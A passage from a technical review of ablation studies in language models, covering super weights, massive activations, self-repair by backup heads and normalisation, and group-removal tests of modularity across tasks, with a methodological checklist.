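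*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) studied why training produces spare heads, using a mathematically tractable simplified model. When the model had $H$ heads and $F$ hidden features to detect, removing roughly $H - F$ heads did little harm, leaving about one head per feature. The attention weights of an ordinary head must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still attends to something and adds noise. Two variants that relax this rule reduced the noise, and models that used them depended on all the necessary heads together. The number of heads a model can spare therefore depends partly on its attention formula.

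Studies that remove whole layers find less robustness than the head studies suggest. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) removed one layer at a time and tested models on tasks that required written answers. Removing certain layers sharply reduced performance on school mathematics problems and programming, but news summaries stayed about as good. The critical layers differed between the Qwen and Mistral model families. Classification benchmarks had shown much less damage.

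*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) found a similar weakness in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. These models normally do better when they are allowed to write more. Removing a single layer from one model, s1.1-7B, substantially reduced the benefit of raising the limit from 512 to 8,192 tokens. The reason may be that errors build up over many steps. If a removal lowered the chance of getting each step right from 99.9% to 99%, the change would be hard to detect in a test of one step, but the chance of getting 100 steps right in a row would fall from 90% to 37%.

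The ranking of layers by importance also depends on what is measured. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) found that early layers mattered most for predicting text and retrieval, while middle and late layers were essential for reasoning and generating answers. Measuring only perplexity would therefore undervalue the later layers.

### When one weight breaks the model

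Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), however, found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that deleting a single weight can raise a model's perplexity a thousandfold and reduce its accuracy to the level of guessing. They call such a weight a super weight. Apple, where some of the researchers work, reports that Llama-7B has one. Deleting thousands of the model's other unusually large weights, including some larger than the super weight, does only slight damage.

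Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the deletion in five models, using the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed, and all five collapsed. They found no effect in five other models, most of them newer, but in those they deleted the largest weights, whereas Yu and colleagues had looked for weights that cause a spike in the network's activations.

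Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, removed neurons instead. In each of 21 models, they added noise to a short text 100 times, ranked the neurons by how much their activations changed, and zeroed them from the top down until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. Three neurons were enough in several models, while one model took 28.

| Model | What the researchers zeroed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Source |
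|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 super weights | 13.09 | 47,951 | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 super weights | 9.48 | 3,543 | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 of the largest weights | 11.96 | 11.96 | Subramanian and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 4 neurons | 17.74 | 1.58 million | Qin and colleagues |
| Gemma-7B | 3 neurons | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ | Qin and colleagues |

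The two Llama-3.2-1B results suggest that newer models are fragile too, and that Subramanian and colleagues removed the wrong weights. The comparison isn't exact, because one model is a fine-tuned version of the other and zeroing a neuron removes more than zeroing a weight. Fragility also varies between models. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) compared two models that take both images and text. LLaVA-1.5-7b collapsed after losing five neurons, while InstructBLIP collapsed only after losing at least 1,200.

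Qin and colleagues also asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France. With one critical neuron zeroed, it gave "Paris" a probability of 0.738. The probability was 0.457 with two zeroed and 0.000005 with three. They attribute the collapse to the loss of the group. The results fit that explanation, but they would also fit if losing the third neuron were enough to cause the collapse. Zeroing the third neuron alone would distinguish the two explanations.

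### Why fragility does not show integration

The super weight's effects suggest that these collapses don't show the whole network working as one, even though damage at a single point spreads everywhere. The super weight sits in an MLP block, usually in an early layer, and makes the block write an enormous number into the residual stream. According to Apple, this number persists through the later layers at the same size and position whatever the prompt. The weight also makes very common words such as "the" less likely as outputs, and removing it sharply raises their probability.

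Researchers call such numbers massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the network uses them. Before each block reads the stream, the model rescales the vector $h$ at each position to a standard length:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries. If one entry dwarfs the rest, the rescaled vector is close to $\pm\sqrt{d}$ in that entry and close to 0 everywhere else, whatever the other entries were. Later layers therefore read nearly the same vector at that position every time. Sun and colleagues describe massive activations as implicit parameters, because they work like fixed settings of the model and carry almost no information about the input.

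Attention heads use these fixed vectors as attention sinks, which receive attention that isn't needed elsewhere. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed one MLP block's contribution at the first token in LLaMA3 8B. This prevented the massive activation from forming and eliminated the sinks throughout the network.

We can build this dependence into the separate-tasks system from the previous section, where A outputs one bit and B another, by adding a part C that always outputs 1 and multiplying both outputs by it. Zeroing C fixes both outputs at 0 and lowers average accuracy from 1 to 0.5, as much as removing A and B together. The system now has a single point of failure, but it is still completely modular. A and B do separate jobs and never interact, and C adds nothing to the integration measure $I$ because it never varies and so has zero entropy.

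The fragile point may not be necessary. Sun and colleagues suppressed massive activations by changing the network's design, without making it worse at predicting text. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites earlier work in which massive activations did not form when the model had explicit bias parameters, which are fixed numbers that training can set directly. If a network can have the same ability without the fragile point, we cannot infer from the fragility that the ability depends on integration.

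### Huang's controls on GPT-2 small

In the head studies, random variation would put some head at the top of the ranking even if no head did anything special. Huang worked out what it takes to rule this out. Huang wrote 200 test sequences, used half of them to choose heads, and measured the effect on the other half. In each sequence, GPT-2 small read four common words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and had to supply the fourth.

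The first problem was a coding mistake, which Huang found in an existing program. GPT-2 small's attention block outputs 768 numbers at each position, and each of its 12 heads computes 64. The program removed a head by zeroing the corresponding 64 of the 768 outputs, but the output projection has already mixed the heads by then. The correct version zeroes the head's 64 numbers before the projection. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured in the two ways had a correlation of only 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads had none in common.

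For the rest of the study, Huang used the correct version and measured log-probability, because accuracy was near its maximum on copying and at its minimum on the arithmetic task used for comparison. On the held-out test sequences, removing one of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, which multiplies the word's probability by about 0.66. The heads were removed one at a time, so this average doesn't show the effect of removing all five together.

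Huang compared this figure with 1,000 random sets of five heads, whose average effect was 0.029 nats. Another 1,000 sets, drawn from the same layers as the top five, averaged 0.051 nats. None of the random sets had as large an effect as the top five. Huang reports a p-value of (0 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.001, the smallest possible with 1,000 draws. The ranking was stable, with a correlation of 0.974 between the two halves of the data.

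The five heads matter for copying, but they may matter just as much for other tasks. Four of them are in the first two layers, where damage can affect every later layer. To test for this, Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 nats for the top five heads and 0.011 for random sets, with a p-value of 0.078. The evidence that these heads are specific to copying got weaker in a larger run with 500 examples per task, which Huang had committed to report whatever the outcome. The difference for the top five shrank to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274.

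The result differed in DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2 with 72 heads, where the top five heads passed the specificity test (p = 0.001). The coding mistake was just as serious in this model, with a correlation of 0.001. On Huang's ladder of claims, the GPT-2 experiment establishes that the heads have a causal effect that holds up on new data, but it does not establish that they contribute specifically to copying or show what they compute.

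A low starting score may also explain one of Keng and Sun's results. Besides choosing definitions, their model had to judge whether a word was medical jargon in its context. On that task, removing the highest-ranked components did about as much harm as removing random ones, and Keng and Sun concluded that the task relies on the combined contributions of many components. But the intact model was right only 58.8% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy could fall less than nine points before reaching chance, which left little room for the two kinds of removal to differ.

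### How the replacement value changes the verdict

Huang zeroed the heads and did not try mean or resample ablation, so some of the 0.412 nats may come from feeding later layers a value that never occurred in training. Such values must have caused at least some of the damage in the super-weight and neuron experiments. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a model that had lost all its information and guessed evenly among them would have a perplexity of about 256,000. The damaged Gemma-7B's perplexity was more than a quadrillion times higher. Lost information alone can't explain that, so the zeros must also have caused what Li and Janson call spoofing.

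A massive activation can be among the most important things in a model when measured by zero ablation, yet hardly matter when measured by mean ablation. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) set these activations in two LLaMA2 models to zero in one test and to their average value in another, and concluded that they act as biases. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) repeated the comparison in more model families and explained that if perplexity hardly changes when the average replaces the real value, the activation must be nearly the same on every input.

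Optimal ablation agrees with mean ablation in this case, because the least harmful replacement for a constant output is that same constant, which does no damage. Optimal ablation also gives a lower bound on the damage from the other methods. Let $g(a)$ be the average loss when the component outputs $a$ on every input. Zero ablation gives $g(0)$ and mean ablation gives $g(\mu)$. Resample ablation gives an average of $g$ over the values that the component produces, since the replacement comes from an unrelated input. Optimal ablation finds the minimum of $g$, so none of these can be lower. The best constant deletes just as much information about the input, so any damage above the minimum is due to spoofing.

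The choice of ablation method also changes which components look important. On the sentences about Mary and John, Li and Janson compared several methods with a more careful procedure, which replaces a component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names. This keeps everything except the information the task needs. The rankings from optimal ablation had a correlation of 0.907 with those from the careful procedure, compared with about 0.83 for mean and resample ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. The careful procedure requires someone to design matching sentences for each task, while optimal ablation requires only a search for the constant that replaces the component's output. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts that search at the component's mean and adjusts the constant for up to 1,000 steps.

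Zeroing a part tests whether the network, as it stands, can work without that part's output, while optimal ablation replaces the output with the best constant to test whether the network needs the information the part carries about the input. The second test is more relevant to integration, because a constant carries no information about the input that other parts could combine with their own. But the best constant depends on the task and the data, so a component that looks unimportant on sentences about Mary and John may still matter elsewhere.

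### A checklist for single removals

Before claiming that one part of a trained model matters for a task, a researcher should:

1. Check that the code removes that part and nothing else. For a head, this means acting before the output projection and confirming that the original output returns exactly when the ablation is switched off.
2. Measure log-probability or another continuous score, and report how far the intact model is from the floor and the ceiling.
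3. Try more than one replacement value. If zeroing does great damage and the mean does little, the network relies on a constant.
4. Choose the part on one set of examples and measure its effect on another.
5. Compare the effect with that of random parts of the same kind, including parts from the same layer.
6. Test at least one unrelated task before calling the part specific, and include tasks with long written answers before calling it dispensable.
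7. Say whether the model had any further training after the removal.
8. Limit the conclusion to what the test removed. A part that the model can lose alone may have a backup, or later heads may make up for it, so a claim that a whole group is dispensable requires removing the whole group.

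## How trained models compensate for a removed part

Removing a part can do little damage because later parts of the network change their output in response and make up for some of what was lost. Researchers can measure this self-repair because a transformer's final scores are very nearly a sum of separate contributions from its parts.

### Measuring self-repair

A component's direct effect is the amount it adds to the right token's score, or logit. To find out how much of a lost head the network replaces, a researcher:

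1. runs the intact model and records the head's direct effect on the right token's score
2. replaces the head's output, usually with its output on unrelated text, and lets all later components respond
3. records the change in the score
4. subtracts the change in the head's own direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, write this as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

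In Rushing and Nanda's example, a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score. Replacing the head's output removes that 0.5, but the score falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Comparing each later component's direct effect before and after the replacement shows where the 0.3 came from. If removing a helpful head makes the later components do worse, the self-repair value is negative, and Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage.

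The method covers only what a head adds directly to the output. A head that works by passing information to other heads may have almost no direct effect.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) first discovered self-repair by accident, while working out how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John for *Interpretability in the Wild*. Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with averages, the right name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers named the eight strongest "backup name movers". Only four of these had behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Two had copied both names equally, and the other two had favoured the wrong one.

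*Conditional Co-Ablation* later measured this compensation. Removing the name movers raised the eight backup heads' direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68, while the lead fell from 2.57 to 2.29.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same thing in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They named the effect after the Hydra, the mythical monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required factual knowledge and replaced the output of one whole attention layer at a time. In one example, when they ablated layer 18, layer 20 contributed much more than before.

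Late MLP blocks, which tend to lower the score of the most likely token in the intact model, also lowered it less when the layer that had promoted the token was removed. For ablations in the middle of the network, these two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

Rushing and Nanda tested whether this also happens with single heads and ordinary text by ablating each head of Pythia-1B on a million tokens from its training data. For many heads, the rest of the model compensated for part of the lost effect, which is called self-repair, but on average it did not compensate fully for any head. The amount varied so widely from token to token that a head's average self-repair is a poor guide to any single prediction. Sometimes the model overcorrected, and the correct token's score rose above its original value. One head in the smaller Pythia-410M had a substantial direct effect with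 no clear relation to the damage from removing it.

### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair involves no other head or neuron. Rushing and Nanda saw it even for heads in Pythia-1B's last layer, which have nothing after them except the final normalisation. This step divides the stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the new factor $S'$ is smaller and everything that remains gets scaled up:

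$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the right token's score is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale reproduces the earlier example almost exactly, even though no other component has changed its output.

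Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores about 30% of an ablated head's direct effect on average, after capping each token's figure between 0 and 100%. They treat the estimate as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. They also describe the 30% as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. The replacement value also matters. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, resample ablation reduced the norm of the residual stream in 91% of cases, and zero ablation reduced it in every case.

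A second source of compensation is heads that normally lower the score of the right answer. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied one such head in GPT-2 small. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends back to that word and lowers its score. In "All's fair in love and", earlier layers favour a second "love", and suppressing it helps the model predict "war". In the sentences about Mary and John, the right answer is a name that has already appeared, so the head lowers its score too. When the name movers are missing, the head has less of a prediction to suppress, so it lowers that score by less. This head and another like it accounted for 39% of the self-repair by later components.

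Backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied. When the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to that name more and raise its score.

Single neurons can also do a lot of the compensating. For one head in Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda found that the most helpful neuron in the last MLP block replaced at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that help most differ from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

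*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes how repair can happen even inside one head. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so removing one position shifts its weight to the others. Suppose two positions hold the same information and have weights of 0.45 each, while a third has 0.10. If we remove the first position, the second one's weight rises to 0.82. The information still gets 0.82 of the attention, down from 0.90, so the first position looks unimportant.

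We have a full breakdown of the repair for one model, GPT-2 XL. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed ten name-copying heads from it and measured 0.97 points of repair. The remaining heads and MLP blocks supplied 0.51 points, weaker suppression supplied 0.32, and normalisation supplied about 0.14.

### Tests in newer and larger models

Gupta and colleagues then compared six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same kind of sentence. Because the number of heads needed for a task varies between models, they measured each model at the same loss of direct contribution, 0.5 points. The smallest model recovered 0.55 points, ending slightly above where it started, while the largest was still down 0.38 points. This is partly because the smallest model suppresses the right name more before the heads are removed, by 1.1 points compared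 with 0.2 in the largest, so there is more suppression to reduce.

Wang's 2026 study of communities of heads seems to suggest the opposite. Removing a model's five main induction heads reduced its ability to continue a repeated sequence by as much as 63.7%, but by only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. Wang interprets this as stronger compensation in the larger models. But five heads are a smaller fraction of a larger model and may contribute less to this ability even when the model is intact. Gupta and colleagues' comparison avoids this problem, although it covers only one task.

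Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to come to the rescue were active all along. They tested instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families on judging whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting these neurons, the researchers changed their signal by degrees. A dose $\lambda$ of +1 is the neuron's normal value, −1 is its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later part $r$ supported the verdict, and found that the support roughly followed a straight line:

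$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later parts, of which 68 had a reliable slope $\gamma_r$. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which they call counterweights. A counterweight opposes the main signal in the intact model and opposes it less as the signal weakens. We would expect a dormant backup to stay flat and then switch on at some point. Lines fitted to the results at three doses predicted the results at two doses in between, with a median error of 9% of the response range. The count of 52 is less informative, because the researchers had picked parts whose outputs promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

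Opposition of this kind is common in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer partly reverses what the previous layer added. The effect appears on nearly every token and mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. To test for a causal link, they scaled one layer's contribution. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output sometimes pointed in the same direction as the missing contribution, partly replacing it.

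Self-repair also occurs outside language models. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data. Later layers compensated for the loss of a middle or late layer, but not an early one.

### Why models can compensate

Models don't lose parts in normal use, so it is puzzling that they can compensate when one is removed. Wang, Variengien and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step and so favours spare capacity. But DeepMind's Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout, still showed the Hydra effect. McDougall and colleagues also found a weaker form of copy suppression in Pythia models trained without dropout. The reversals between neighbouring layers were missing only from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi, two model families whose designs include dropout.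 Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair. It may still encourage backup heads, but these models differ in too many other ways to tell.

McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training might sometimes break a component by accident, which would reward robustness as dropout does. None of these studies tested this "natural dropout" hypothesis.

Rushing and Nanda favour another idea, iterative inference. On this view, each layer improves a running prediction of the next token, and several heads can do the same job. The first suitable head does it and leaves a signal in the residual stream that it is done. If that head is missing, the signal is absent, so a later head does the job. As evidence, they gave the backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. They also had the impression that models do not repair the loss of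 induction heads, which would count against the idea, but Wang's later results suggest that at least some models do.

Overlap between heads also changes during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed two heads in Pythia-14M that help interpret ambiguous words. At step 2,000, removing both did much more damage to their layer's representations than removing either alone. By the end of training, removing one of them did nearly as much damage as removing both. Heads that compensate for each other early in training may therefore not do so in the finished model.

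The heads that suppress copying may exist to prevent overconfidence. Raising the probability of a word from 0.98 to 0.99 reduces the training loss by only 0.01 nats if that word is right. If another word is right and has all the remaining probability, the loss rises by 0.69 nats. McDougall and colleagues found that GPT-2 small is overconfident on balance, and that removing the direct effect of their main suppression head makes it underconfident. Most other heads make the model more overconfident.

 

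If the head's purpose is to prevent overconfidence, self-repair is a by-product of a mechanism that corrects ordinary predictions. McDougall and colleagues caution that the effect on confidence could also be incidental, and that the head may have formed just to stop earlier layers from copying words too readily.

Gupta and colleagues found a related pattern in the four smaller Pythia models, where the correct name's lead rises above its final value partway through the network and then falls. Suppression broadly grew and shrank with this overshoot during training, which fits the idea that suppression corrects the overshoot but does not establish it.

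### Parts that cancel each other

A group of heads can also look unimportant because its members have opposite effects. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, studied five models that take both images and text. They asked the models questions that presupposed something false, such as the presence of an object that was not in the picture, and counted how often the models accepted the false premise.

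Replacing each head's output with its output on a neutral question about the same image showed that some heads drove the hallucination and others resisted it. Zeroing the driving heads lowered the hallucination rate in all five models (in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, from 44% to 22%), and zeroing the resisting heads raised it. Zeroing equal numbers of both gave a rate between those two results, often close to the original rate or above it. A researcher who tested only the combined group could have concluded that these heads had little effect on hallucination.

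But heads can cancel each other's effects without interacting. Suppose one head adds 1 to the wrong answer's score and another subtracts 1. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, even if neither head responds to the other. Showing interaction requires removing the heads that raise the score and measuring whether the output of the heads that lower it changes. GPT-2 small's suppression heads pass this test, since their output depends on the name movers.

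### Compensation as evidence of dependence

On a fixed input, a later component can change its output only if something it reads has changed. If removing one head changes a later head's output, the later head must depend causally on the first, either directly or through parts in between. The total effect of a removal can be small even when later components change a lot in response, so a small total effect is not evidence that the parts are independent.

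Gupta and colleagues measured the hidden part by removing name-copying heads while holding the main responding heads at their normal outputs:

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the right name's lead | Fall with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the removal looks harmless or even slightly helpful unless the other heads are prevented from reacting. In the largest, the changes in the remaining heads' direct contributions add up to only 0.07, but holding just the backup heads fixed increases the damage by 0.30. The sum may be small because some heads' changes offset others.

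As in the small systems, measuring how a part reacts to the removal also distinguishes a standby, which changes when the main part is removed, from a second copy, which does not. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that a perfectly dormant standby can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part if one examines each part only in the intact model.

### Is the reaction only rescaling?

One objection is that normalisation responds to the removal of any component. If the response only makes everything slightly larger, it results from a formula in the architecture and reveals little about how the network organises its work. Rushing and Nanda take this objection seriously and suggest that many cases of self-repair may be uninteresting side effects of putting a model in a state it never encounters in training.

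*Conditional Co-Ablation* tested whether rescaling explains the backup heads' growth in importance by holding the normalisation factors at their normal values. The known backup heads kept about 80% of their growth, while the average growth of the other heads fell below zero. The response also depended on which heads were removed. When heads were ranked by how much more important they became after the name movers were removed, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. After the removal of other sets of three heads, matched for damage and depth, the figure was about 40%, compared with 50% by chance. Rescaling alone would not produce such a specific response.

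Ahmad and colleagues estimate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5% of the responses they checked. They replaced a signal with its opposite, which does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector, so this figure may not apply to ordinary ablations.

A specific reaction to a removed part doesn't have to involve integration. Later layers read what earlier layers wrote, so some dependence is unavoidable, and the chain in the small systems had this dependence without combining any information. Ahmad and colleagues' linear fit splits a counterweight's contribution into a part of its own and a part that follows the main signal. That looks more like passing on one signal with its sign reversed than like joint computation.

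A part that multiplies two signals still responds linearly to each one when the other is fixed, so a straight-line response does not rule out that the part combines them. Backup heads may do something like this, because the name movers affect where they attend while the text supplies what they copy. Researchers would have to vary both signals together to find out.

The reactions are also fairly local. In the Chinchilla examples, one later attention layer compensated while the others hardly changed, and Patrawala and colleagues found reversals mainly between neighbouring layers. These reactions are evidence against complete independence, but a network of separate groups, each with its own backups, could react the same way.

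## Group removals tested across many tasks as evidence of modularity

Later parts of a network can make up for a lost one, so removing a single part reveals little about whether that part has a job of its own. Another design removes whole groups of parts and measures the damage on many tasks. Researchers find the units that matter most for one task, remove them all together, and record how far accuracy falls on every task in the set. Then they repeat this with the units for the next task. If $U_s$ is the group of units chosen on a source task $s$, the results form a matrix with one entry for each source task $s$ and target task $t$:

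$$D_{st} = \text{accuracy}_t(\text{intact}) - \text{accuracy}_t(\text{without } U_s)$$

Here is an invented example, with losses in percentage points:

| Units removed | Addition | Multiplication | Verb agreement | Plurals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For addition | 40 | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| For multiplication | 28 | 45 | 2 | 1 |
| For verb agreement | 1 | 2 | 35 | 20 |
| For plurals | 2 | 1 | 22 | 30 |

The large numbers form two blocks, one for arithmetic and one for grammar. Units chosen on one arithmetic task also matter for the other, but hardly matter for grammar. We would expect this pattern from two modules.

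If only the numbers on the diagonal were large, each task would have its own units, and no part of the network would correspond to "arithmetic" in general. A row of large numbers would suggest that every task needs those units, as with the few neurons whose removal makes a whole model collapse. A column of large numbers would mean that one task is easy to disrupt. If all the numbers were about the same, the tasks might rely on the same components, or the removal might be too coarse to separate them.

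### The logic of double dissociation

Any arithmetic task and any grammar task in the example form a double dissociation. A single dissociation could just mean that one task is harder. *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network* (Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson, 2024) gives the example of a bad knee, which may prevent running but not walking.

We can state exactly what a double dissociation adds. Suppose tasks A and B both depend on one resource, and accuracy on each rises with the amount $r$ that is left. If lesion 1 leaves less of the resource than lesion 2, then

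$$f_A(r_1) \le f_A(r_2) \quad\text{and}\quad f_B(r_1) \le f_B(r_2)$$

Lesion 1 must therefore impair both tasks at least as much as lesion 2 does. If lesion 1 impairs A more and lesion 2 impairs B more, the two tasks can't depend on that one resource alone.

Neuropsychologists often accept a weaker pattern, in which one patient is much worse at A than at B and another is much worse at B than at A. Damage to a single resource can produce this pattern. For example, mild damage might lower A to 60% and B to 90%, while severe damage lowers A to 50% and B to 20%. The patients would have opposite profiles, but the second would be worse at both tasks. Comparing the same task across lesions, down a column of the matrix, is therefore safer than comparing different tasks after one lesion.

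### Forty-six tasks in six language models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) used this design to test whether language models divide their work as the human brain does. The study covered six instruction-tuned models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The 46 tasks came from four domains, each of which neuroscientists associate with a different brain network.

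| Domain | Number of tasks | Example | Brain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | choosing "are" after "The keys on the table" | language |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 | multiple demand |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | whether charcoal absorbs or reflects light | intuitive physics |
| Social reasoning | 9 | how someone feels after winning a competition | theory of mind |

Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has checked many of these tasks against brain recordings, so their assignment to networks is partly a hypothesis.

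Each problem had a slightly altered version, such as 130 − 129, with a different answer. The researchers kept only problems where the model got both versions right. If a model did so on fewer than 60% of a task's problems, they dropped that task for that model. Guessing would get both versions right 25% of the time.

The models have between 1.3 million and 2.5 million MLP neurons each, too many to test one at a time on every problem. Han and colleagues estimated each neuron's effect by attribution patching:

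$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right)\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's activation at the last token before the answer, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the original problem's answer's lead over the alternative's. Suppose a neuron has the value 3.0 after "The keys on the table" and 0.5 after "The key on the table", and the gradient is 0.02. Its score is 2.5 × 0.02 = 0.05, which is roughly how much the lead of "are" over "is" would shrink if we replaced 3.0 with 0.5. A neuron whose value differs between "key" and "keys" but doesn't affect the verb scores zero. A neuron that is necessary for every sentence also scores zero if its value is the same in both versions.

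They summed each neuron's scores over a task's problems and took the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. To compare two tasks, they divided the number of neurons in both sets by the number in either. This overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains, which means a task shares roughly 23% of its top neurons with another task in its domain and 6% with a task outside it. Tasks in the same domain therefore have mostly different top neurons, but even tasks in different domains share far more than the 0.1% or so that two random sets would.

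The neurons for all four domains lay mostly in the same middle and late layers, and only the language neurons had a substantial presence in the early ones. When the researchers grouped the tasks by neuron overlap alone, the groups matched the four domains well (0.78 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

### What the removals did

Overlap does not show that the neurons matter, so Han and colleagues removed each task's top neurons while the model worked on another task. They did this by replacing the neurons' activations with the values the same neurons had on the alternative version of the target problem.

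They left out the diagonal of the matrix, where the source and target are the same task. Attribution patching had picked each task's neurons because swapping their values should change that task's answer, so a drop in accuracy on the same task would mostly confirm that the selection had worked. This left 46 × 45 = 2,070 pairs. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

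| Domain | Its neurons removed, its other tasks | Its neurons removed, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons removed, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Formal reasoning weighs heavily in the averages because it supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counts equally, the averages become 19.1 and 2.4 points. The separation was clearest for language and weakest for social reasoning, where the difference was not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146). All six models showed the overall pattern.

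Two checks count against the explanation that these groups reflect vocabulary alone, such as materials in physical problems and feelings in social ones. First, Han and colleagues ran the same overlap analysis on GPT-2 small, which can do the language tasks but almost none of the reasoning tasks. The analysis separated language from everything else but did not separate the three kinds of reasoning. Second, grouping the tasks by the similarity of their wording matched the domains less well, with scores of 0.04 to 0.39 on the same index. Shared formats are harder to rule out, because seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. GPT-2 small fails at these tasks, so its results don't show whether a capable model has neurons for that template.

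The amount of damage depended heavily on the method. Han and colleagues tried several versions on Qwen2.5-32B, and these figures give each domain equal weight:

| Share of neurons removed | Replacement value | Loss in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | alternative problem | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1% | alternative problem | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.1% | mean | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.1% | zero | 5.0 | 0.7 |
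| 1% | alternative problem | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| 5% | alternative problem | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Replacing the neurons' values with their mean or zero causes a loss within a domain about a quarter as large as replacing them with values from the alternative problem. The values from the alternative problem also give the rest of the network evidence for the wrong answer, so the larger figures reflect how strongly these neurons can steer the model more than how badly it does without them.

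The replacement also keeps everything the two versions of the problem have in common. If we change a lump of charcoal to a knife blade, a neuron that handles grammar may have almost the same value in both sentences, so swapping it will do almost nothing. This could explain some of the independence between domains. But zeroing doesn't preserve such values, and zeroing the language neurons still lowered scores by 8.5 points on other language tasks and only 0.7 on the remaining tasks.

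The specialisation also becomes weaker as the groups get larger. Removing 0.05% of neurons does about 13 times as much damage within a domain as outside it, while removing 5% does 2.6 times as much. The most important neurons are fairly specialised, but the many weaker ones are much less so.

### Language-selective units
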